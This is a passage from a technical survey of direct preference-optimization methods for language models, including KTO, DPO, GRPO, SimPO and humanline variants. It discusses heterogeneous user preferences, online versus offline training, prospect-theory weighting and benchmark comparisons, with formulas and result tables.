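The third result is that preferences don't determine how satisfied people are. Suppose one user's rewards for two answers are 1 and 0, and another user's are 5 and 4. Both choose the better answer 73% of the time under Bradley-Terry, and both have the same best policy. KTO's curve, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference point of zero, gives the first user values of 0.73 and 0.50, and the second user values of 0.99 and 0.98. The first user likes one answer and is indifferent to the other, while the second is very satisfied with both.

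The proof requires the reference point to stay fixed when all rewards rise together. This is reasonable if users' expectations come from elsewhere, such as another company's chatbot. But KTO's reference point is the policy's average reward. If every reward rises by 4, so does the average, and the values stay the same. The theorem therefore assumes a different kind of reference point from the one in KTO's derivation.

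The KTO loss doesn't recover the information that preferences leave out either. The two users have the same best policy, so they have the same log ratios, and KTO's value function depends only on those and the reference point. Any extra information has to come from the labels. The first user would presumably click thumbs-up on only one answer and the second on both, a difference that a preference pair can't record.

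Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. That seems unlikely, because KTO's labels in that experiment came from splitting preference pairs and so contained no more information about satisfaction than DPO had.

### Noise, or different people?

The ten raters could have split seven to three for different reasons. They may all hold the same mildly favourable opinion and click a little carelessly. Seven may love the answer and three detest it, and they would give the same ratings again tomorrow. Or several may hardly care and have picked a button at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a version of this problem for anonymous comparisons between two answers. Unless the feedback is unanimous, the data determine only the average preference, not how much of the disagreement is lasting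 or how many people have no real preference.

The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. A developer should clean up careless clicks, but might offer personalised models to people who want different things, and should ask a further question where people are indifferent. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a variant of DPO that estimates, for each pair, the chances that its label is correct, flipped or really a tie. In tests with 5% to 30% of labels deliberately flipped, it did best at every noise level. The experimenters knew the flipped labels were errors, but in real data the same correction could treat a minority's sincere preference as a mistake.

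Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, work out what DPO learns from a mixed population. They assume users fall into types, each following Bradley-Terry with its own scores. With enough data, DPO's log ratios then rank answers by Borda count, the chance that a random user prefers the answer to a random alternative from the data. IPO uses the same quantity as its objective. When KTO's labels come from split pairs, an answer's share of desirable labels is its share of comparisons won, so with equal weights KTO pushes up answers that win more than half of their comparisons.

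Borda count can favour an answer that nobody likes much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of user want summaries of different lengths. The last two rows extend the example to single labels.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's score | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B's score | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C's score | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
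| Comparisons won against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Approval, if people approve of scores of 1 or more | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Approval, if people approve of scores of 2 or more | 33% | 0% | 33% |

The medium summary has the lowest average score, but DPO prefers it because it narrowly wins the most comparisons. Comparisons understate strong preferences, because a lead of 4 points counts for little more than a lead of 3. Labels can strengthen the preference for the medium summary or reverse it. KTO raises the medium summary and lowers the others if people label summaries good even at low scores, but lowers the medium summary most if they require high scores. A squared error on the scores would recover the averages, but only if a 4 from one person means the same as a 4 from another.

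Borda count also depends on which alternatives the data contain. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two types of user disagree about two answers, and raising the share of a third answer in the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the first two. They found similar effects in Pew Research Center opinion polls, after estimating scores for groups with different political leanings. In one poll, Pew asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Borda count ranked the third of the four options first, although every group ranked it second or third, while "not at all likely" had the highest average score. Across 1,519 questions, changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking in 20% of cases and the top choice in 9%. The scores came from a model of choice and the options were survey answers, so these figures don't measure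 how often a chatbot's answers would change places. Single labels avoid this weakness if each person judges the answer by itself.

### How much a method can recover

Shirali and colleagues prove that, under any continuous model of choice, no method can rank answers by their average score across people from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Knowing that the same person made two of the choices helps, because her choices together give some information about how much people differ. The researchers use this information to correct DPO's loss.

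If every type judges every pair, a direct loss can reach the right answer by training only on the pairs where all types agree. In the summary example, the members of a panel with one user of each type all agree on whether the short or medium summary is better only 9% of the time, so training discards the other 91% of the judgments. When they agree, they pick the short summary 73% of the time, which matches the average scores. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every direct loss of this kind that converges to the right policy must discard the disagreements.

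They tried this on Llama-3-8B, with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The ranking implied by ordinary DPO matched the average score in 67.4% of test cases, and the agreement-only version matched it in 71.7%. A separately trained reward model did much better, at 89.6% and 93.9%. They suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores, relabeling the data and then running DPO. This would bring back the separate networks that direct losses were meant to remove, and it requires knowing each person's type.

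Gölz and colleagues ask how bad the damage can get. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. Let $s$ measure how sharply users' choices respond to differences in utility (Gölz and colleagues call it $\beta$). If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

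$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is about 2.5 at $s = 5$. The proof uses a small minority that loves one answer and a large majority that slightly prefers all the others. For instance, let 9.2% of users give answer $a$ a utility of 1 and everything else 0, while the rest give $a$ zero and everything else 0.04. Every comparison then comes out even, so the data look like coin flips. Yet $a$ has an average utility of 0.092, and every other answer has 0.036.

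RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse than the bound. Their distortion is at least about $s$ for large $s$, and it can grow exponentially when a KL limit keeps the policy close to the reference model. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in a majority of comparisons, matches the bound exactly. These are worst-case results, and the exponential one needs comparison data very different from the reference model's answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match.

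Their bounds don't cover single labels, which could in principle do better. Gölz and colleagues mention an older voting result by Caragiannis and Procaccia that has a direct analogue for thumbs-up data. If the chance that a user votes for an option equals her utility for it, the vote count is an unbiased estimate of total utility. Answer $a$ would then get a thumbs-up from 9.2% of users and the other answers from 3.6%. KTO with equal weights would still push all of them down, since none has an approval rate near 50%. With weights that balance the two labels, the threshold falls to the average approval rate and $a$ rises. However, real users may not click in proportion to their utility, and if each user approved only answers above a sharp personal threshold, the labels would again lose the information about how strongly users prefer an answer.

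*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many times each user must answer before average utility can be recovered. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews other proposals, which include collecting ternary judgments, and inferring hidden types of user while training a separate policy for each type. With separate policies, the developer also needs a rule for choosing which one answers a given user.

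### The objection to majority rule

Ethayarajh and colleagues, who proposed KTO, point out a fairness problem with it. With equal weights, KTO resolves contradictory feedback in favour of the majority. This conflicts with theories of justice such as John Rawls's, which judges social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. They add that the usual data sets don't represent the wider population, and that a widely used model could make people's preferences more alike because users adapt to the models they talk to.

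This is more serious if the same people keep losing. Suppose 60% of users prevail on each of ten prompts. If that 60% is a new random group each time, each user can expect to get their way on six prompts. If it is always the same group, the other 40% never get their way. Anonymous labels look the same in both cases, so a developer can't detect the second case without some record of who gave which label.

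Rawls's rule, which maximises the score of the worst-off type, is hard to apply to preference pairs even with such a record. Comparisons fix each type's scores only up to a constant, and a different constant could change which type is worst off. Shirali and colleagues show that only a weighted sum of the types' scores gives a well-defined problem, which rules out Rawls's rule. Thumbs-up data give an absolute level of approval, so a developer who knew the groups could pick the answer with the highest approval rate in the least satisfied group.

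If people approve of summaries they score 1 or more, that rule picks the medium one of the three, because it is the only length that all three types approve of. On this view, what Shirali and colleagues call the promotion of mediocrity is the fair compromise. They accept that the choice of rule is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues hope that cheap binary feedback will make it easier to hear from under-represented groups and to serve them different models. KTO's loss has no mechanism for either, so both would depend on how the developer collects the labels and divides up the users.

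## Fresh samples, fixed data and the perception of probability

DPO, KTO and the other direct losses usually train offline, on answers that someone collected before training began. In online training, the current policy writes new answers as it learns, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. Developers can combine most losses with either kind of data. Online training generally produces better models, but it is slower and brings back a separate scorer. If researchers understood why fresh answers help, they might be able to get the same benefit more cheaply. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, claim to have done this with a part of prospect theory that KTO leaves out. (This is Sijia Liu, not the Liu of *LiPO*.)

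### Same judgments, better policy

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training under closely matched conditions. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human raters and used it to relabel four public data sets. They trained the offline policy directly on these labels. For the online policy, they trained a smaller preference model on the same labels, then used it to judge pairs of answers the policy generated during training. Both policies were 770-million-parameter T5 models trained with the IPO loss.

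At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policy generally won more comparisons, and its best result was higher on all four data sets. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so tuning doesn't explain the online policy's advantage.

This result is puzzling because the online policy had no extra judgments from the original raters. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model can only lose information from the preference data, and that sampling from the policy can't create new information. They prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if training finds the exact optimum and the reward model and policy can represent the same reward functions.

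Swamy and colleagues still found a gap between online and offline training. Using Pythia models and a summarization task, they trained a reward model on the same preferences as the offline policy. The online policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones under the reward model became a new preference pair. Both policies used the DPO loss with the same settings. GPT-4o judged the online policy's summaries better, and the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points as the researchers varied the amount of preference data. A round of online training even improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same preferences.

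### Coverage, generation and search

One possible reason is that fixed data cover too few answers, so probability can move to answers outside the data without changing DPO's loss. Suppose the data in the toy case compare only A with B. The best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18. A policy with probabilities of 0.029, 0.016 and 0.955 has the same DPO loss because the ratio of A to B is the same, but it almost always writes C, the worst answer. Online training would detect this because the policy would write C and the reward model would score it. The KL divergence, which RLHF measures on the policy's own answers, would also be higher, at 0.52 compared with 0.32 for the best policy.

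*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a theorem. Swamy and colleagues summarize it as showing that DPO and IPO need broader data coverage than online RLHF to keep the policy near the reference model.

Tang and colleagues tested the coverage explanation by saving every answer and label from an online run and using them as a fixed data set. Training on these data in their original order reproduces the online run. Shuffling them at random keeps the same answers, but the resulting policy was little better than the ordinary offline one on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, which used Chat Arena conversations, it came close to the online result. A little shuffling did no harm, so training seems to work with answers that are slightly out of date. Swamy and colleagues also report that giving DPO an explicit KL penalty doesn't fully close the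 gap with online training. Coverage is probably only part of the explanation.

Better answers don't solve the problem either. When Tang and colleagues trained a new policy offline on pairs generated by a policy that had finished online training, the new policy was only slightly better than the SFT model and much worse than the policy that had generated its data. Answers from a model close to the one they were about to train helped more.

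Tang and colleagues instead suggest that offline training makes a policy better at classifying answers than at writing them. They used each policy to rank pairs of answers by checking which answer had the higher log ratio. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the training pairs correctly. Online policies ranked slightly fewer than half correctly, yet they wrote better answers. Among the offline policies, those that ranked pairs more accurately did not generally write better answers.

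This can happen because a policy can rank a pair correctly while making both answers less likely, and the preferred answers did become less likely in these experiments. In online training, each update changes the probability of an answer the policy itself generated, so it affects the policy's output more directly. This description seems right, but it leaves open which assumption of the equivalence theorem fails.

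Swamy and colleagues think the reason is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and a reward model only has to learn to judge. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy that is best for this fairly simple reward, whereas DPO searches through all policies, including ones that are best only for very complicated rewards. In support, they found that reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO policies did, although both started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same pairs. A reward model much smaller than the policy was also nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as a reward model the same size as the policy.

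If this explanation is correct, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this by limiting summaries to two words, and the advantage shrank to about one point. They also scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words from a human-written summary appear in the same order. Judging by this measure requires the human summary, and a policy with access to it could copy it, so judging is no easier than writing. Online training gave no improvement in this test.

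Both results fit the hypothesis, but they have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed data set covers them better. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model couldn't accurately predict overlap with a reference summary it wasn't given, so the online policy was probably trained on inaccurate scores. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against the others. All their experiments used summarization and Pythia models from 2023, but they expect the gap to be larger for tasks that need long-range planning.

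### GRPO and slightly stale answers

Online training of reasoning models often uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a simplified form of PPO. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, with scores $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Every token in the answer gets this advantage, which goes into PPO's clipped loss. If four answers to a maths problem score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. The group average replaces PPO's value network as the baseline.

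Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how fresh the answers need to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they copied the policy's latest weights to the model that generated the training answers. For maths, a program checked the answers, and each preference pair contained a correct answer and an incorrect one. For general instructions, they used 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and a reward model picked the best and worst answers.

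The table shows accuracy on the Math500 test after maths training, and scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, after instruction training. GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval 2, whose scores are corrected for length, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

| Method | Generator refreshed | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
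| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9 | | |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 updates | | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The offline answers also came from the model about to be trained, so another model's writing style can't explain the gap. The answers went out of date as the policy changed. On maths, refreshing the generator every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. On instruction following, Lanchantin and colleagues found refreshing every 100 updates too unstable. Refreshing every 10 matched online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but scored 7 points lower on Arena-Hard. Refreshing less often makes it easier to generate answers in parallel with training.

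These results also depend on the reward model used for scoring, which favoured long answers. Answers generally grew longer during online instruction training, so Lanchantin and colleagues chose the final models using a reward adjusted for length. Online instruction training alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, while training on both tasks together raised it to 57.3. The researchers tested only one starting model.

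They also found that when the reference model stayed fixed during online DPO on maths, the answers became extremely short and the reward on validation problems fell. Updating the reference model along with the policy avoided this. Humanline makes a similar change.

### How people weigh probabilities

Prospect theory's weighting function describes how likely an outcome feels. KTO leaves out the decision weights that come from this function, and Liu and colleagues restore them.

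If a person has a chance $a$ of getting an outcome at least as good as a given gain, prospect theory replaces $a$ with

$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^{\gamma}}{\big(a^{\gamma} + (1-a)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

At $\gamma = 1$, people perceive probabilities accurately. For most people, $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, which makes small probabilities feel larger than they are and large ones feel smaller. The table uses $\gamma = 0.61$.

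| Actual chance | 1% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance | 6% | 26% | 42% | 61% | 91% |

The gamble that pays $100 with probability 0.8 and loses $100 with probability 0.2 was worth about $30 with the value function alone. Adding these weights, with the same $\gamma$ for gains and losses, lowers its value to about $1.

When a gamble has several possible gains, the weight of each is the perceived chance of doing at least that well minus the perceived chance of doing better. Suppose a gamble pays $100 with probability 0.2 and $50 with probability 0.6. People perceive the 80% chance of at least $50 as 61%, and the 20% chance of $100 as 26%. They therefore overweight the extreme outcome, giving the $100 prize a weight of 26%, and underweight the more ordinary $50 prize, which gets only 35%.

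For a language model, Liu and colleagues again treat an answer's log ratio as the outcome. They assume that people distort the probabilities of good and bad answers in the same way as the probabilities of winning and losing money. Let $\omega$ be the perceived distribution of outcomes and $Q$ the distribution in the training data. They prove that the average value $u$ under the two distributions satisfies

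$$|u(\omega) - u(Q)| \le \|v\|_\infty\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,Q)}$$

where $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest size the value function can reach. So if the training data resemble what people perceive, maximising value on the data also roughly maximises perceived value. Fresh samples follow the policy's real probabilities, and perceived probabilities follow them too, with some distortion. Answers from a much better or worse model may follow neither. Liu and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why online training works, alongside coverage, generation and search.

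The theorem shows that a close match to human perception is enough to keep the error small. It doesn't show that online sampling gives a closer match, although the abstract describes this as proved. That claim rests on a sketch of what the curves might look like. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the error, so a poor match doesn't guarantee a large error.

### Clipping as a limiting case

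Liu and colleagues then argue that PPO and GRPO already contain a form of this distortion in the clipping step, which PPO's designers introduced for stability. They start from rejection sampling, which draws from one distribution using samples from another. For a token sampled from the reference model, let $q$ be the policy's probability for it divided by the reference model's. If $q$ never exceeds $M$, one can draw a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and keep the token when $q \ge MU$. With $M = 4$, this keeps a token with $q = 2$ half the time and one with $q = 0.4$ 10% of the time. The kept tokens follow the policy's distribution.

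To follow the perceived distribution instead, the test has to account for the weighting function. Liu and colleagues argue that a long answer with real probability $p$ has a perceived probability of approximately $p^\gamma$, so the chance of keeping a token should be proportional to $q^\gamma$. To get this chance, we replace $U$ with a number drawn from a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters that set its shape, here $\gamma$ and 1.

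They next allow both parameters to take any positive value and add a second test for the inverse ratio $1/q$. They call the result humanline sampling. If both parameters grow towards infinity in a fixed proportion, the random threshold settles on a single number. A token then passes both tests only if

$$\epsilon_P \le q \le \epsilon_R$$

and tokens outside the range have no effect on the gradient. Setting the limits to $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ gives the clipped term in PPO and GRPO. The actual PPO and GRPO losses also contain an unclipped term, which can let tokens outside the range affect training.

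The limit is mathematically correct, but it leaves out most of the psychology. Human weighting corresponds to a first parameter of at most 1 and a second parameter of exactly 1, which keeps the threshold random across its whole range, whereas clipping requires both parameters to be infinite. Human weighting and clipping therefore belong to the same flexible family, but clipping isn't a special case of how people perceive probability.

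The approximation $p^\gamma$ is also a problem because it requires the chance of any more extreme outcome to be negligible. That can't be true of an ordinary answer, since many better answers may be possible. The approximation also weights an answer by its probability alone, whether the answer is extreme or ordinary. Raising every token's probability to a power below 1 and rescaling is the same as raising the temperature, a standard sampling setting, which makes a model's choices more random.

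### The humanline changes

In practice, Liu and colleagues use clipping instead of the random test because it is faster and more stable. They make two changes to DPO, KTO or GRPO and call the result a humanline variant.

The first is to keep updating the reference model. Every $k$ steps, the trainer computes the loss and its gradient, copies the policy's current weights into the reference model, and only then updates the policy. With $k = 1$, the reference model is always one update behind, so a log ratio measures only the last update's effect.

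The second is to clip each token's ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 (−1.5 and 1.5 on the log scale) before it enters the loss. Suppose an answer's three tokens have log ratios of 0.2, −0.1 and 2.5. Without clipping, the answer's log ratio is 2.6. With clipping, it is 1.6, and the third token has no effect on the gradient. KTO also clips the ratios of the mismatched answers that set the reference point. GRPO clips the ratios again inside its own loss.

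Liu and colleagues tested the variants on Llama3-8B-Instruct with UltraFeedback prompts, using the reward model ArmoRM's scores for both the offline and the fresh answers. Their online KTO works in rounds of 1,024 prompts. The policy generates eight answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring answer is labelled desirable and the lowest-scoring undesirable, unless their scores are almost equal. After 32 updates, the new policy becomes the reference model for the next round. This labelling method worked better than labelling answers by whether their scores passed a threshold, probably because comparing answers to the same prompt accounts for differences in difficulty between prompts.

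The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates corrected for length, with the uncorrected rates in brackets. GPT-4.1 was the judge.

| Loss | Offline | Offline, humanline | Online | Online, humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 (14.1) | 22.2 (14.7) | 22.5 (19.5) | 22.8 (18.8) |
| DPO | 18.1 (16.1) | 24.8 (20.2) | 25.0 (23.0) | 26.8 (23.6) |
| GRPO | 15.5 (12.6) | 25.2 (18.1) | 25.1 (18.8) | 26.1 (21.6) |

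After the length correction, online training did 1.3 to 1.6 times as well as offline training, and the humanline variants closed this gap using only the offline data. Without the correction, humanline KTO gained just 0.6 points over offline KTO, while online KTO gained 5.3. Humanline KTO's answers were 15% shorter than offline KTO's, so its apparent success depends heavily on the length correction. The uncorrected gain was larger with answers written by Gemma2-9B-Instruct, where humanline raised KTO's win rate from 15.3% to 20.3%.

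Training with humanline GRPO took about twice as long as ordinary offline GRPO, while online GRPO took more than 12 times as long, hence the claim that humanline is over six times faster than online GRPO. The online run alternated between generating answers and training, and overlapping the two would narrow the gap. The GRPO baseline was also weaker than it could have been, because Liu and colleagues used only two answers per group to keep the amount of data equal. Every advantage was therefore 1 or −1, however far apart the two scores were.

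For maths, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO. Sampling 64 times as many answers every 64 steps, instead of sampling at every step, made the model significantly worse. With the humanline changes, the same schedule matched online GRPO, and both models solved 59.3% of the test problems. Here $k$ had to be between about 12 and 24, since updating the reference model at every step made training collapse. However, Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO matched online training on maths with answers up to 100 updates old, without any clipping derived from human perception, so a delay of 64 steps isn't always harmful.

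### Which fixed data work

Humanline variants don't work with all data. Liu and colleagues found that the probability of the answers under the starting model is a useful guide to which data will work. They sorted the training answers by average log-probability per token, and training on the lowest quarter gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. The averages in that quarter ranged from −1.03 to −0.36, or typical token probabilities of about 36% to 70%.

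The effect was large for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma2, which they trained with DPO.

| Training data for Gemma2-27B | Loss | Corrected win rate | Uncorrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from Llama3-8B | DPO | 48.6 | 32.4 |
| Answers from Llama3-8B | Humanline DPO | 56.3 | 44.5 |
| Answers from Gemma2-9B | DPO | 56.6 | 45.2 |
| Answers from Gemma2-9B | Humanline DPO | 67.5 | 61.4 |
| Fresh answers | Online DPO | 66.5 | 74.2 |

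Changing the source of the answers helped about as much as changing the loss. Humanline DPO matched online DPO only with answers from the smaller Gemma model, and only after the length correction. This agrees with the finding by Tang and colleagues that offline training works better on answers close to what the starting policy would write. A developer using humanline should therefore check that the policy assigns the answers reasonably high probability, which rules out much of the data that would otherwise be easiest to reuse.

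### A simpler explanation for the gains

Updating the reference model accounts for most of the improvement from the two changes. Liu and colleagues found that without it, performance was as bad as with the ordinary offline loss. They offer a psychological argument for it, that people's standards rise as the model improves. But this is a claim about the reference point, and the weighting function doesn't determine how often to update the reference model.

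A simpler explanation is that moving the reference model lets the policy keep learning from data that would otherwise have nearly stopped affecting it. In ordinary KTO, an example's influence fades as its log ratio moves away from the reference point. At $\beta = 0.25$, the value used in these experiments, a good answer whose log ratio is 20 above the reference point has less than 3% of its maximum influence on the policy. If the reference model is only one update behind, the same answer might be 1 above the reference point and have 98% of its maximum influence. DPO's weights likewise stay near one half when the reference model is this recent.

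One drawback is that the policy no longer has a fixed model pulling it back, which could explain why updating the reference model too often made training unstable. Also, if log ratios stay close to zero, KTO's S-shaped value function, another part of prospect theory, is nearly a straight line over the range that matters and becomes almost irrelevant. The humanline variant may therefore weaken KTO's protection against wrong labels.

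The comparison between online and offline training has a related weakness, because the online runs reset the reference model at the start of every round while the ordinary offline runs never changed it. Some of the original gap may therefore come from the moving reference model rather than fresh answers. An online run with a fixed reference model would help separate the two effects.

Resetting the reference model wasn't enough to match online training, though; clipping was also necessary. Liu and colleagues also tried an earlier method that copies the weights after an update, and it did much worse even at the best interval they found. Clipping's success can also be explained without appealing to how people perceive probability, because limiting the influence of tokens whose probabilities have changed sharply is a standard way to stabilise training. Liu and colleagues chose the limits of 0.22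 and 4.48 because they worked well, not by calculating them from any person's $\gamma$.

The experiments never measured how people perceive a model's answers. ArmoRM labelled the instruction data and GPT-4.1 judged the results, while the maths training rewarded correct answers and formatting. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human utility seems irrelevant to mathematical correctness, but suggest that the method may still help because people express reasoning in language. A general improvement in optimisation would explain the maths result more easily.

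It is also unclear whether the weighting curve applies outside money gambles. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a pilot study in which ten people decided whether to compensate for a robot's possible disturbances. Five compensated at every probability. The other five tended to compensate less than 10% of the time when the chance of a disturbance was 10%, although the curve with $\gamma = 0.61$ predicts that a 10% chance should feel like 19%. The study can't refute the curve, because it was tiny and measured actions, which also depend on how much effort people want to make. To test the curve, Liu and colleagues would need to measure perception directly, but they call this intractable for the huge number of answers a language model can give, and accept the curve as an assumption.

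## How the methods compare in experiments

Most results so far come from researchers testing a method they had just proposed. KTO beat DPO in tests by KTO's designers, and BCO and DRO later each beat KTO in tests by their own designers. Other researchers have since compared KTO with DPO on preference pairs, and KTO usually did slightly worse.

### What a fair comparison needs

KTO and DPO work best at very different learning rates, so each method needs its own search, and the searches should be about equally large. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that, apart from the learning rate, DPO has one main setting to tune, while KTO has three. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that their extra settings give KTO and SimPO an advantage in comparisons. A researcher who tries 60 configurations of one loss and 6 of another will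 probably report a better top score for the first, even if the losses are equally good.

One safeguard is to tune the baseline more thoroughly than the method expected to win. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with a simpler baseline, rejection-sampling finetuning, which trains the policy on those of its own answers that a program has marked correct. The baseline gets 27 tuning runs and GRPO gets a single recipe, so poor tuning of the baseline can't explain a win for GRPO.

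The methods should also train on the same answers. In practice, researchers nearly always start with preference pairs and split them into individually labeled answers for KTO. This compares the losses fairly, but it doesn't test the situation KTO was designed for, where there are no pairs.

Answer length and the choice of judge can each reverse a ranking. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that answers from models trained with a loss called CPO were on average 50% longer than SimPO's. With one of their four models, CPO beat SimPO by 1.6 points on Arena-Hard but lost by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length. They also had two versions of GPT-4 grade each model on MT-Bench, a chat test with 80 questions. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3, KTO scored higher than DPO when GPT-4 was the judge (8.2 against 8.0) but lower when GPT-4 Turbo was (6.9 against 7.0). They concluded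 that MT-Bench separates methods poorly.

### KTO, DPO, ORPO and SimPO on the same pairs

ORPO trains on preference pairs by adding a second term to the ordinary imitation loss. Writing $p$ for an answer's average probability per token, that term raises the odds $p/(1-p)$ of the preferred answer relative to those of the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

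SimPO applies DPO's curve to the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities, after subtracting a fixed margin $\gamma$. Like ORPO, it needs no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log p(y_w) - \beta\log p(y_l) - \gamma\big)$$

Meng and colleagues compared these two losses with KTO, DPO and five others. They trained base models, which had only been through SFT, on UltraFeedback's pairs. They trained instruct models, which the developer had already tuned, on the models' own answers. Each instruct model wrote five answers to a prompt, and a ranking model picked the best and the worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with Arena-Hard win rates in brackets, both judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

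| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Llama 3 8B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 8.4 (1.3) | 6.2 (3.3) | 17.1 (12.6) | 26.0 (22.3) |
| KTO | 13.1 (5.6) | 14.2 (12.5) | 24.5 (17.9) | 33.1 (26.4) |
| DPO | 15.1 (10.4) | 18.2 (15.9) | 26.8 (16.3) | 40.3 (32.6) |
| IPO | 11.8 (7.5) | 14.4 (17.8) | 20.3 (16.2) | 35.6 (30.5) |
| ORPO | 14.7 (7.0) | 12.2 (10.8) | 24.5 (20.8) | 28.5 (25.8) |
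| SimPO | 21.5 (16.6) | 22.0 (23.4) | 32.1 (21.0) | 44.7 (33.8) |

KTO trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with all four models, by 2.0 to 7.2 points. On Arena-Hard, it beat DPO with one model and trailed it with three. Poor configuration of KTO seems less likely to explain these results than those of most comparisons, because Meng and colleagues write that they tuned every baseline thoroughly, and they thank Niklas Muennighoff, who later wrote *Humanline* with Ethayarajh, for advice on training KTO.

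SimPO's lead calls for more caution because its designers ran the test. They traced it to the averaging over tokens. Without this averaging, SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score on the Mistral base model fell from 21.5 to 11.9, below DPO's. Dropping the reference model therefore doesn't explain SimPO's lead, though it cuts training time by about 20%.

### How much of the ranking survives tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses using the same SFT stage and the same hyperparameter search, with at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. Four of the losses are pairwise, meaning they depend on the gap between two answers. The other four are pointwise and push each answer up or down separately, as KTO does.

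The table shows each loss's best result on two tasks. In the first, GPT-4o compared a 3-billion-parameter Llama's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries from the data set. The second is Arena-Hard, where the model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on UltraFeedback. The 95% confidence intervals for Arena-Hard are up to 2 points either way.

| Loss | Type | Summaries, 3B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
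|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% |

KTO isn't on this list, but APO-Zero is almost the same loss. Its formula is

$$-\sigma\big(\beta\rho_\theta(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

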